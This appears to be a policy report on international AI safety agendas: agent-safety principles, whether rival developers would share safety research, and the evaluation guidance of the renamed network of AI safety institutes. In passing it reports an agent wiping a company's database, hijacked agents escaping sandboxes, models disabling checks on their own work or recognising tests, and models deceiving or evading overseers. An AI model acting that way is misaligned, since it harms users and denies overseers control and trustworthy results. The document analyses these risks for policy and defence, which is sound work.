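For officials, the most useful addition may be a short guide that sorts the research into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. The guide shows that the bottlenecks differ widely. In child safety, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot remove. In loss of control, researchers are still looking for reliable tests.

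### One dangerous model, from testing to aftermath

Research in all four areas would be relevant if a developer planned to publish the parameters of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Before release, risk assessment would have to establish what the model can do in the worst case. Testing it with its safeguards on would reveal little, because attackers will remove them. Testers should deliberately retrain the model for harm and measure its capabilities, a procedure that Bengio and colleagues describe as uncommon. Testers also lack a rigorous way to estimate the worst that realistic tampering could produce. An uplift study could show how much the model helps novices and how much it helps skilled attackers. The developer would then need a threshold for how much help is too much.

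If the model fails, the developer could try to build a safer one. Filtering the training data is the best method known for open-weight models, but the strongest evidence for it comes from biology. Cyber skills are probably harder to remove, because repairing a flaw takes about as much understanding as exploiting it. The developer might therefore have to choose between a model that is worse at programming and one that remains dangerous. Researchers do not yet know which capabilities filtering works for.

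Control helps least in this example. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, suspend accounts and switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to copies that people run on their own machines. Cloud providers could still watch for misuse by customers who rent their computers, and researchers are working on chips that can attest to what is running on them. Neither measure would detect an attacker with enough hardware of their own. The developer therefore has the most control when deciding whether to publish the model.

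After a model is released, limiting the harm it causes depends on people other than its developer. Software companies would need to fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, perhaps with AI tools built for defence. Researchers could trace modified versions of the model to identify which one attackers had used, and a shared system for reporting incidents would warn other potential targets. Bengio and colleagues considered this preparation urgent because they expected models with strong offensive skills to spread within months, in some cases as open models with ineffective safeguards.

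### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report covers a narrower subject, AI agents, and a different kind of agreement. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) observes that people increasingly let agents handle sensitive information. An agent can also do damage before anyone has read its output. In July 2025, one wiped a software company's database. Bengio and colleagues compared practices published by developers and cloud companies with guidance from governments and standards bodies, and looked for measures that several of them had arrived at independently. They organized the results into ten principles that cover an agent from design to daily use.

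| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its current task needs |
| Design | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Design | Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Tests match the agent's autonomy and the setting in which it will work |
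| Testing | Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand attacks, including through its tools |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents do not fail through their dealings with each other |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Someone notices if the agent's behaviour drifts after approval |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can pause, stop or reverse its actions, and it cannot prevent them |
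| Operation | Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted as it did |
| Operation | Human oversight | People make the decisions that matter most |

Least privilege is among the most widely accepted principles. Security engineers have long given people and programs no more access than they need. An agent that summarises last week's email, for example, needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. An agent's permissions also have to change as its task does, so that it loses access it no longer needs.

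Along with these limits, developers isolate the agent in an enclosed environment called a sandbox. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, because a hijacked agent could use either one to escape the limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with no network access and can edit files only in their own workspace. DeepSeek has built a platform for running many sandboxes at once. Governments recommend similar measures, though no law yet enforces the principle. China's industry ministry tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges, and Singapore's guidance tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent.

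The division of labour is also fairly clear. The agent's developer builds the permission checks, the organisation using the agent decides what to permit, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment. The weak point is users in a hurry, and Huawei Cloud warns customers who run the open-source agent OpenClaw not to save time by granting permissions with one click, because someone who hijacks an agent running directly on their computer can take control of all of it.

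Research on multi-agent stability is much less developed. Agents that are each safe alone can still be dangerous when they interact, and testing them separately would not reveal these dangers. One agent might invent a figure and pass it to a second, which treats it as fact and passes it on, until a whole group is acting on the error. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, also warns of agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude.

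Companies have some ways to limit the damage. Anthropic restricts how many agents can run in one session and how far they can delegate tasks to each other. Tencent gives each agent its own operating system kernel, so that a crash in one does not affect the others. These measures contain failures but do not predict them. To do that, companies would have to test their agents with other companies' agents, which commercial secrecy hinders. Developers do not currently train agents based on language models to deal with competing or hostile agents. Researchers have made progress on cooperation between simpler systems, but nobody has applied the techniques to frontier AI.

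Accepting a practice commits people to more than accepting a research priority does. People who want more research on multi-agent failures are admitting that we do not know enough, whereas accepting least privilege as good practice means agreeing that we know enough to act now. Outsiders can then ask whether a given company follows the practice. Practices also have drawbacks, since an agent with tight permissions will sometimes have to stop and ask for approval.

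The companion report goes only part of the way towards that stronger kind of agreement. No company signed up to the ten principles. The report infers agreement largely from published documents, which describe what companies say their products do, and it calls its findings exploratory. The principles address agents that are hijacked, misused or faulty, but not an agent that works exactly as built and competently pursues the wrong goal, which is the case that most worries people concerned about loss of control.

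### Is the agenda only a list?

The 2025 edition gives funders little help in deciding which safety research to fund first. IMDA officials call its contents "shared priorities" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, but its two dozen or so subsections are in no order of importance, and none has a budget, timetable or responsible institution. This falls short of the organisers' own aim. Singapore AISI gave "identifying and prioritising such research areas" as a key goal of the 2025 conference, and participants identified the areas but did not prioritise them.

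The 2026 edition is better because Bengio and colleagues picked out the problems that had become critical over the previous year and listed, under each policy area, the research that experts considered most urgent. The lists still total about 35 items, including some repeats. Filtering training data appears in three of the seven areas, so a funder unsure which harm matters most might reasonably start there. But they do not rank the areas against each other, and they admit that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research.

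It is hard to see how the agenda could have ranked research on loss of control against research on sexual deepfakes, because that requires judging how probable loss of control is, and the experts were deeply divided on that. The agenda can guide a funder who already knows which harm to work on, but it can't help a government decide how to divide its money between sexual deepfakes, which are already happening, and a catastrophic loss of control, which may never happen.

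The objection mostly stands on budgets and responsibilities. The 2026 reports say that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces investment in safety, but they do not propose a sum that would be enough. The main report calls on companies and governments in general terms. Only the companion report assigns tasks, and it does so by role, saying what a cloud provider should do but not which providers have agreed to do it.

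The Singapore Consensus deliberately omitted policy research, as The Decoder pointed out in 2025. Song and colleagues stated that technical solutions were "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety. The narrow scope was still sensible in 2025, since the researchers had little time and those from rival countries can probably agree on tests and filters more easily than on regulation.

By 2026 the exclusion of policy research was harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical solutions would be "far from sufficient" and doubted that a lack of science was the main obstacle. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not led companies to act. If that is right, one more paper on filtering abusive images may do less good than a study of why companies do not use the filters they have.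 Bengio and colleagues partly accept this. Their 2026 priorities include research into why organisations fail to apply existing safeguards, and they ask policymakers to set up better reporting by frontier developers. Both come close to the policy research they had ruled out of scope.

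## Why rivals might share safety research

Song and colleagues hoped that competitors would work together on parts of the research agenda in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). They call these parts areas of mutual interest, meaning research and information that "developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Their examples include carefully defined risk thresholds, some research on dangerous capabilities, records of serious incidents, and assessments of how well companies' safety frameworks work. In 2026 the drafters added others, including filters that keep dangerous material out of training data and chips that can attest to what is running on them.

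The definition of an area of mutual interest was also loosened to one where developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating". This is weaker because a company that would lose nothing by sharing its research may still have no reason to share it.

### The argument and its source

The drafters never set out their argument formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. AI accidents and misuse harm everyone, including the competitors of whoever caused them.
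2. Some safety knowledge gives little competitive advantage to those who have it.
3. Sharing that knowledge does not hand a rival dangerous capabilities or secrets.
4. So each side gains by sharing it.

Song and colleagues support their argument by citing *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few days before the Singapore conference. The paper is hardly independent, since its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the Consensus. Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks of cooperation and deliberately leave its specific benefits to later work. Their paper is therefore quite informative about the second and third premises, but we need other evidence for the first premise and the conclusion.

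### Does everyone lose from an accident?

Song and colleagues write that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur". This is hard to dispute for the worst incidents, because an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody could switch off would not stop at a border.

There is some evidence that the American and Chinese governments worry about similar AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. The researchers found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But one of their main American sources was President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded, and they judged the degree of overlap through discussion, without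 formally measuring how often they agreed. The areas of strong overlap also include transparency towards users, which a government can want without caring whether a rival's AI is safe.

The premise is weaker for companies and for everyday harms. If a chatbot leaks its customers' data, some of those customers will go to a competitor. The second International AI Safety Report also points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a fake intimate image harms the person it depicts but may not harm the company whose model produced it.

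The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals have reason to share safety research because a bad enough incident would hurt the whole industry, as accidents did with nuclear power. This is reasonable, but it applies only to incidents that frighten the public. The argument is therefore stronger for catastrophes, which have not happened yet, than for the harms that companies cause now.

### What a rival could learn

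Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperating on safety could go wrong. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance. It could help a rival catch up with the leading country. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure would require describing that infrastructure in detail. Finally, a hostile partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by planting a backdoor in shared software.

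They then consider how far these risks apply to four areas where people have proposed cooperation or already begun it.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | More suitable |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government or company steers the rules to its own advantage | More suitable |
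| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more powerful or harmful systems | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Testing how much a model could help an attacker | The tests reveal secrets, or ways of getting more out of a model | Less suitable |

Verification may be safe for rivals to work on together because it usually means checking a claim that someone has already made, which reveals less than an open-ended investigation. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against hidden ways of cheating, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. However, methods for verifying the use of computing power are still at an early stage, and need a lot of work before rivals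 can rely on them.

Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because they record what all the parties already know, so nobody gives away or learns much. Rivals would gain mainly from following the same procedures, which would let them compare results and notice when someone falls short. The political risk is greater than the technical one, since governments and companies have long used standards bodies to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese efforts of this kind but consider them the exception.

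In the other two areas, some work is safer to share than the rest. Computing power is sensitive because it is useful for almost anything, and a partner could use it for purposes outside the agreement. Software for running tests is much less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have both released some. Rivals could also work together fairly safely on tests for false or biased answers. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share because a tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can be useful beyond testing. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers have since included that phrase in the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

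All of this is informed judgement, since Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much any project had leaked. Projects within an area also seem to differ at least as much as the areas differ from each other, so officials would learn more by assessing each project than by looking at its area.

Song and colleagues slightly overstate the findings. They list "certain" verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising and cite Bucknall and colleagues for all three, although Bucknall and colleagues had found evaluations to be one of the harder areas. The word "certain" makes this defensible. They also warned in 2025 that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. In 2026 the drafters dropped that warning from the corresponding passage, although more capable models had made it more relevant.

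### When sharing pays

Even if all three premises are true, one side might not gain from sharing. Suppose a developer has made a safety finding. It gains *b* if a rival uses the finding and becomes safer, loses *c* by sharing it, and would gain *r* from a similar finding by the rival.

If *b* is greater than *c*, the developer should share its finding whatever the rival does. The United States seems to have been in this position in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by mistake. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, which kept *c* low.

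If *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *r*, both developers do better by exchanging findings than by keeping them secret. But each does better still by taking the other's finding and keeping its own secret. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the two need some way to hold each other to the exchange. If *c* is greater than *b* + *r*, both do better by keeping their findings secret.

The 2025 definition of an area of mutual interest describes the case where *b* is greater than *c*. The 2026 definition requires only that *c* be small. For the argument to work, *b* must also be large enough to matter, which means that the rival must use what it receives.

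Someone must also pay for the research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which the Singapore drafters cited in 2026, applies the economics of public goods to this problem. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each company or country can wait for somebody else to provide them. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding to hold back AI safety too, since a company bears the cost of its safety work while others share the benefits.

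Sharing a finding may cost almost nothing once the research is done. But if companies expect every finding to be shared, each has less reason to fund the next one. Mutual interest is therefore a better explanation of why rivals would share safety research than of why they would do enough of it.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a large country may have so much to lose from unsafe AI, and so much money, that it pays for safety research whatever others do. But safety and capability are often hard to separate, since some safety measures improve a system's abilities and others require an advanced system to carry them out. The country might therefore keep its safety tools private to protect its lead, even though sharing them would make everyone safer. This view is more cautious than the Singapore Consensus, although several of the same researchers contributed to both.

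Companies that share safety research also risk breaking competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American developers may avoid working together because they fear an antitrust case, even where the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows. Exchanging test methods is probably less risky than agreeing to pause development, which looks more like competitors restricting output. Felstead proposes legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing American rules for joint research. This would help American companies share with each other, but it would not affect export controls or the secrecy of Chinese and American security agencies.

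### Boeing and Airbus

Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety standards and information. They write that aircraft manufacturers "voluntarily share data about aircraft accidents" and that AI companies or countries might do the same.

The comparison leaves out the institutions that make aviation's openness possible. A regulator must certify each type of airliner before airlines can fly it, and can ground every plane of that type if something goes wrong. After a crash, official investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, whether or not the manufacturer agrees. Under international rules, their job is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to talk to them. Passengers' families can also sue. A manufacturer that hides a fault therefore risks losing a great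 deal of money and the right to sell the plane.

Even aviation companies do not always share safety information. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the American regulator about the plane's flight-control software. If Boeing withheld what it knew under that much scrutiny, we should not expect too much from voluntary disclosure by AI companies, which face much less.

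Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report to the authorities. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that China licenses certain AI systems. But these regimes are separate, and they lack common rules like those that let an airliner certified in one country fly to another.

Accident investigation is further behind. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. They add that countries still need a common definition of an incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information with each other, but Felstead found very few public details of how this works. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the right to examine a company's records. A respondent in *Prioritization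 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggested that governments could encourage competing developers or their insurers to report incidents and share information. Involving insurers is sensible because they lose money when accidents are repeated. Singapore's proposed pilot scheme for incident reporting would be another start.

Liability is weak because, as Bengio and colleagues note, harm from AI is often hard to trace. When a plane crashes, everyone knows who built it. But if a criminal uses an altered copy of an open-weight model to write a convincing scam message, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who built the model.

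Aviation safety rules developed slowly. According to Blomquist and colleagues, they began with local and national worries about particular carriers and only later became international. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes how aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness directives through decades of learning from failures. This gradual approach is encouraging for AI harms that are frequent and limited, but much less so for a catastrophe, because even one failure may be too many.

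AI incident reports also need some confidentiality, at least for a while, because details of how someone got past a model's safeguards may help others do the same before the developer can fix the flaw. Details of a plane crash, by contrast, seldom help anyone cause another. Another difference is that Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, while the Singapore agenda has to work between the United States and China, which both regard AI as important to their military power. The nuclear devices are a better precedent for sharing between enemies, but they were a single simple technology. Nobody has yet shown that an arrangement as extensive as aviation's can survive that degree of mistrust.

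### Three cases

Suppose American and Chinese developers wanted to agree on a risk threshold under which nobody would release a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon. All three premises hold because an epidemic would threaten both countries, no customer chooses a chatbot for its risk threshold, and the parties can describe the outcome they want to prevent without revealing how to cause it. Bucknall and colleagues would class this as a protocol, one of the areas they consider more suitable for cooperation. The main danger is that one side proposes a threshold that only its own models satisfy.

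But a threshold is useful only if developers keep to it, and one that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a related problem, using a mathematical model to study when two competing firms would slow down without a government making them. In the model, safety, which includes the state of research and of institutions, improves at a fixed rate. In the strategy the paper describes, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. So self-interest can produce restraint, but even the restrained leader goes past the safety threshold. Each firm also has to know how advanced the other is, which in practice would require the verification tools that researchers have yet to build. And because the rate of safety improvement is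 fixed, the model cannot show how much firms would gain by speeding up safety research together.

It is thus easy to share a threshold, even though obeying it is hard. The governments that failed to propose any thresholds before the Paris summit could have proposed them without giving away secrets. They were more likely held back by the burden of obeying a threshold and by a lack of political will.

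**A test set for biological weapons knowledge.** Now suppose that one country's experts have written several hundred difficult questions, with answers, to test whether a model knows enough to help an attacker. The first premise is as strong as before, and the second mostly holds, since few companies would gain customers from such a test. The third fails because good questions show which steps the experts consider difficult, and the answers explain how to get past them. The questions may also reveal what a government knows about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical score lets anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

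The experts could still share something less than the test. They could publish their general method, or warn other countries that a particular model had done alarmingly well, which Song and colleagues think is in the discoverer's own interest. They could also run the questions on a rival's model through the kind of secure arrangement that outside auditors need, and early trials suggest that this can keep the testers' data private. A rival might not believe a warning alone, suspecting that the testers had invented the result to delay its product, so the two sides would need a way to check results without revealing the questions.

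Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models follow instructions better. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that they would rate highly. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers or ignore what its user asked for. The method counts as safety research, and everyone has some interest in its spread. But the second premise fails, because customers pay for a model that does what they ask. The third fails too, because a rival's army or intelligence service would also like such a model. Bucknall and colleagues use this method as their example of safety research that also improves performance.

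The argument from mutual interest therefore implies that a developer with a better version of the method should keep it secret. Yet researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and developers around the world adopted it. Researchers often publish because they want credit and their field expects it, whether or not a rival benefits. Blomquist and colleagues note that open publication has been the norm in AI safety. American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. So rivals have shared a good deal of research that fails the test of mutual interest, but they may share less as governments come to treat AI as a matter of national security.

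## The safety-institute network and its turn to measurement

Governments' AI testing bodies had begun sharing safety methods before the Paris summit, and in November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the AI safety institutes, or offices that do similar work, of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

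By the end of 2025 the members had dropped "safety" from the Network's name and were describing its work as measurement. Critics of the Paris summit had wanted common tests of frontier models, so it matters whether the members also changed what they were willing to work on together.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network originated in an annex to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders heavily hedged their ambition for a network, listing steps they "may" take and qualifying several with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In a press release the same day, the UK government went further and promised that nations would align their research, standards and testing. Germany and Italy signed the statement but have no seat of their own in the Network, where the EU represents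 them. Kenya joined the Network without having signed the statement.

Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw the risk that nothing definite would follow. Their paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written before the first meeting, urged the members to agree on objectives, deliverables and timelines.

The network's members met in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement. The United States took the first chair, and NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* lists four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with more of the world. The members also agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks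 of advanced AI. They said these assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million, all of it for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images that people use for fraud or sexual abuse.

At the same time, the American institute set up a taskforce with the US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers. So even before the change of government in Washington, the Americans were doing some of the most sensitive testing domestically and using the Network mainly to work on common methods.

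### New names in London and Washington

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

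Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute and might now leave them unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

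These complaints are reasonable, but most are not about frontier risk. The governments at Bletchley had worried most about weapons and cyberattacks, and the British institute kept both. The announcement's one gap is that all its examples involve people misusing AI and none involves loss of control.

The American change went further. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that the administration had drafted a press release renaming the institute, which had not taken part in the Paris summit, but largely keeping its duties, including international work. The name announced on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) dropped "safety" as well, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship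 and regulations" that others had imposed in the name of national security.

The mandate is closer to the old one than Lutnick's language suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for dangers to national security, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Officials could easily use the word "demonstrable" to set aside loss of control, a risk experts disagree about precisely because it has not been demonstrated.

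CAISI was also told to examine the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for hidden backdoors. It would represent the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties give CAISI a good reason to stay in an international group that writes guidance on testing, whatever the US government thinks of AI safety.

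### A new name for the Network

In July 2025 the institutes' directors met in Vancouver alongside ICML, the machine-learning conference. They were still meeting under the network's old name. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of every member except Kenya.

The members changed the Network's name in San Diego in early December, at a meeting that CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, another large AI conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why the old name no longer suited them. The release is mostly about trust, which British officials wanted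 so that people would adopt AI, and it does not contain the word "risk". In the trade press, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the loss of "safety" as part of a pattern.

On 13 February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit, the members published eight points they had agreed on in San Diego, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also decide whether they are testing a model at its best or as people normally use it, and check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and give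 the uncertainty in the results. Evaluators should design tests that resemble real use and consider different languages and cultures, since a model's safeguards may work better in some than in others.

Few professional model testers would object to any of this. The members explained the need for objectives with the sentence "Evaluations should be done for a reason." Still, a common reporting format lets institutes compare their reports, which is difficult when each one describes its methods differently or not at all.

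The members left five questions open. They had not settled what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether evaluators should use risk models, which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. This disagreement remained fifteen months after the same ten members had set out, in 2024, to build a common basis for assessing risk.

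### How to test a model, according to the Network

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned their principles into practical guidance in July 2026, when they met in Seoul, again alongside ICML. Their *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built. It draws heavily on draft guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and it assumes evaluators will use existing tests.

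An evaluator testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon should first write down the purpose of the test, because it affects every later decision. An official deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, for example, needs different evidence from a company choosing between two models.

The evaluator then defines exactly what to measure. "Dangerous biological ability" is too vague to test, but "ability to answer graduate-level questions about viruses" is specific enough. If the test involves several skills, the evaluator should measure them separately to avoid mistaking trouble reading a diagram for ignorance of biology.

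Evaluators have to consider construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice exam about viruses may be a valid test of what a model knows, but it would be a poor test of whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than working out why an experiment failed.

The evaluator next chooses benchmarks by surveying what is publicly available, reading some of the questions, and rejecting benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard. If all the leading models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can't distinguish between them. If the questions are on the web, the model may have seen them in training, so a private set is better. Scores from human experts help to show whether, say, 10 per cent is a good result.

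The evaluator also needs a protocol, which sets out the questions, the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the grading method. The evaluator should grade every model the same way, but the prompts can differ, because wording that suits one model may handicap another. Someone comparing how models respond to a particular prompt should keep it fixed, while someone looking for the most a model can do should adapt it.

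Capability elicitation means drawing out the abilities a model already has, to the level that the test's purpose requires. In the example, the model might refuse some questions about viruses and answer others in a format that the grading software cannot read. The evaluator could reword the instructions, give the model more time to reason, and record whether its safeguards were on. The model's score might then rise from 40 to 70 per cent although it had learned nothing, so an evaluator who stopped at 40 would have underestimated the danger.

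Elicitation can also lead to an overestimate. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until the model does well on certain questions has partly fitted the prompts to those questions. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and recommend splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, uses 70 to 80 per cent to tune the prompts and settings, and does not look at the remaining 20 to 30 per cent until the final test. These percentages are rules of thumb, and the tuning set can be a smaller share of a very large benchmark.

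The split makes the final score less precise. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. If an evaluator keeps 46 of 200 questions for the final test and the model answers 38 of them correctly, its score is again 83 per cent, but the interval widens to roughly 69 to 91 per cent.

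After writing and labelling the code, the evaluator runs a small part of the test to catch mistakes before running the whole test. The members recommend ready-made software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. They also want evaluators to keep complete logs and record the model's version and the company that served it, because the same model can perform differently on different providers' machines.

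Debugging goes on throughout, since a model may have found the answers online or disabled the part of a program that was checking its work. If another language model does the grading, the evaluator should compare a sample of its marks with those of human graders. The evaluator should also look for and report any signs that the model has recognised the test. But the members acknowledge that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. An evaluator who follows all the advice may therefore still be wrong about how the model will behave outside the test.

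### What the guidance leaves out

The members' first document does not cover how to build a new test, judge a model's work at the level of a professional, or study a model in an open-ended real setting. It also excludes the five kinds of work below, which matter most for frontier risk.

| What an official might want to know | Work needed to find out | Covered in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know a lot about dangerous biology? | Automated questions and answers | Yes |
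| Can users get past its safeguards? | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses | No |
| Can it carry out a long cyberattack by itself? | Agent tests | No, though much of the advice carries over |
| Would it deceive the people overseeing it? | Propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do | No |
| How much would it help a novice attacker? | Human uplift studies | No |
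| Are the results bad enough to hold it back? | Interpretation | No |

Most of the concern about frontier AI falls in the lower rows of the table. The severe risks that ministers named at Seoul in 2024 include help with chemical or biological weapons, which calls for measuring uplift, and evasion of human oversight, which calls for propensity and agent tests. The automated tests in the Network's guidance would show only whether a model has some of the knowledge and skill it would need in either case.

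The omission of interpretation is odd because the members had named it a priority in San Francisco. Without agreement on how to interpret results, two governments could get the same score from the same test on the same model and still disagree about whether it should be released. They would need an agreed risk threshold to settle the matter. Interpretation is probably where technical officials come closest to making a political decision, so it is understandable that they left it for later.

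The narrow scope is partly justified. New evaluators are likely to start with automated tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat, and the members refer readers to other guidance on agents and uplift. They say they may cover the missing subjects later and that evaluators should combine several methods. Automated tests are also a useful screen, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses, even after careful elicitation, may not need an expensive trial with human volunteers. The screen is now less useful for frontier models, because several developers already say they cannot rule out a high risk in biology.

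By then, outside evaluators were asking for much more than guidance on benchmarks. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 researchers and other practitioners called on all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and examine training, safeguards, oversight and serious incidents as well as the models.

### The open questions, and agents next

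Four members addressed the open questions separately in a series of posts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with products built on models. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong, while a customer-service system built on it may invent a refund policy, or pay out the wrong refund if it can act by itself. Evaluators should therefore test the product with its real tools, filters and memory, in an environment isolated from live services. For an agent, they should check whether it succeeded, how it did the task, and whether it did what it claimed to have done.

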